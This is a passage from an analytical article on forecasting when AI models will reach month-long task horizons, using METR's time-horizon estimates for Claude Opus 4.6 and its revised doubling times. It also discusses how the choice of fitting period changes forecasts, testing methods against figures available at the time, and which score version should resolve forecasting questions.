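Revisions to the level and revisions to the trend affect a forecast very differently. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That is 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of about 12 hours. The wait is about 500 days with METR's doubling time of 131 days, and about 630 days with the 165 days that METR had estimated before its January revision.

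| Change in METR's figures | Effect on the forecast for one month of work | Effect on the forecast for one year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's horizon cut from 14.5 to 12 hours | About 5 weeks later | About 5 weeks later |
| Doubling time cut from 165 to 131 days | About 4 months earlier | About 8 months earlier |

Correcting one model's horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, but revising the doubling time shifts later dates more.

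The choice of period can matter more than either revision. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019. At that rate, the wait for models that can do one month of work would be about 745 days, eight months longer than under the estimate for models since 2023. Future corrections won't settle which period is the better guide, because that depends on whether the faster recent growth continues.

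Extrapolating from a single model is risky too. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at one doubling every 131 days, going from the low end to the high end would take about 16 months. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem but doesn't remove errors shared by the newest models.

Forecasters also need to test their methods on the results that were available at the time. A method that uses today's corrected horizons to "predict" the results of 2025 relies on information nobody had in 2025. McKenzie describes a database the OECD built partly to prevent this mistake in economics. It stores the figures as countries first published them, so economists can check how well a forecasting model would have worked at the time. METR's published results would allow a small version of the same test.

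Forecasting questions that depend on a score should state which version of the score counts. Suppose a question asked whether any model would have a time horizon of at least 12 hours by the end of February 2026. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have made the answer yes, but the correction on March 3 put the model one minute short. The question could use the first published figure, which gives a quick answer, or wait several months for corrections, which gives a better measure of what the model could do. Either rule would be fair if the forecasters knew it in advance.
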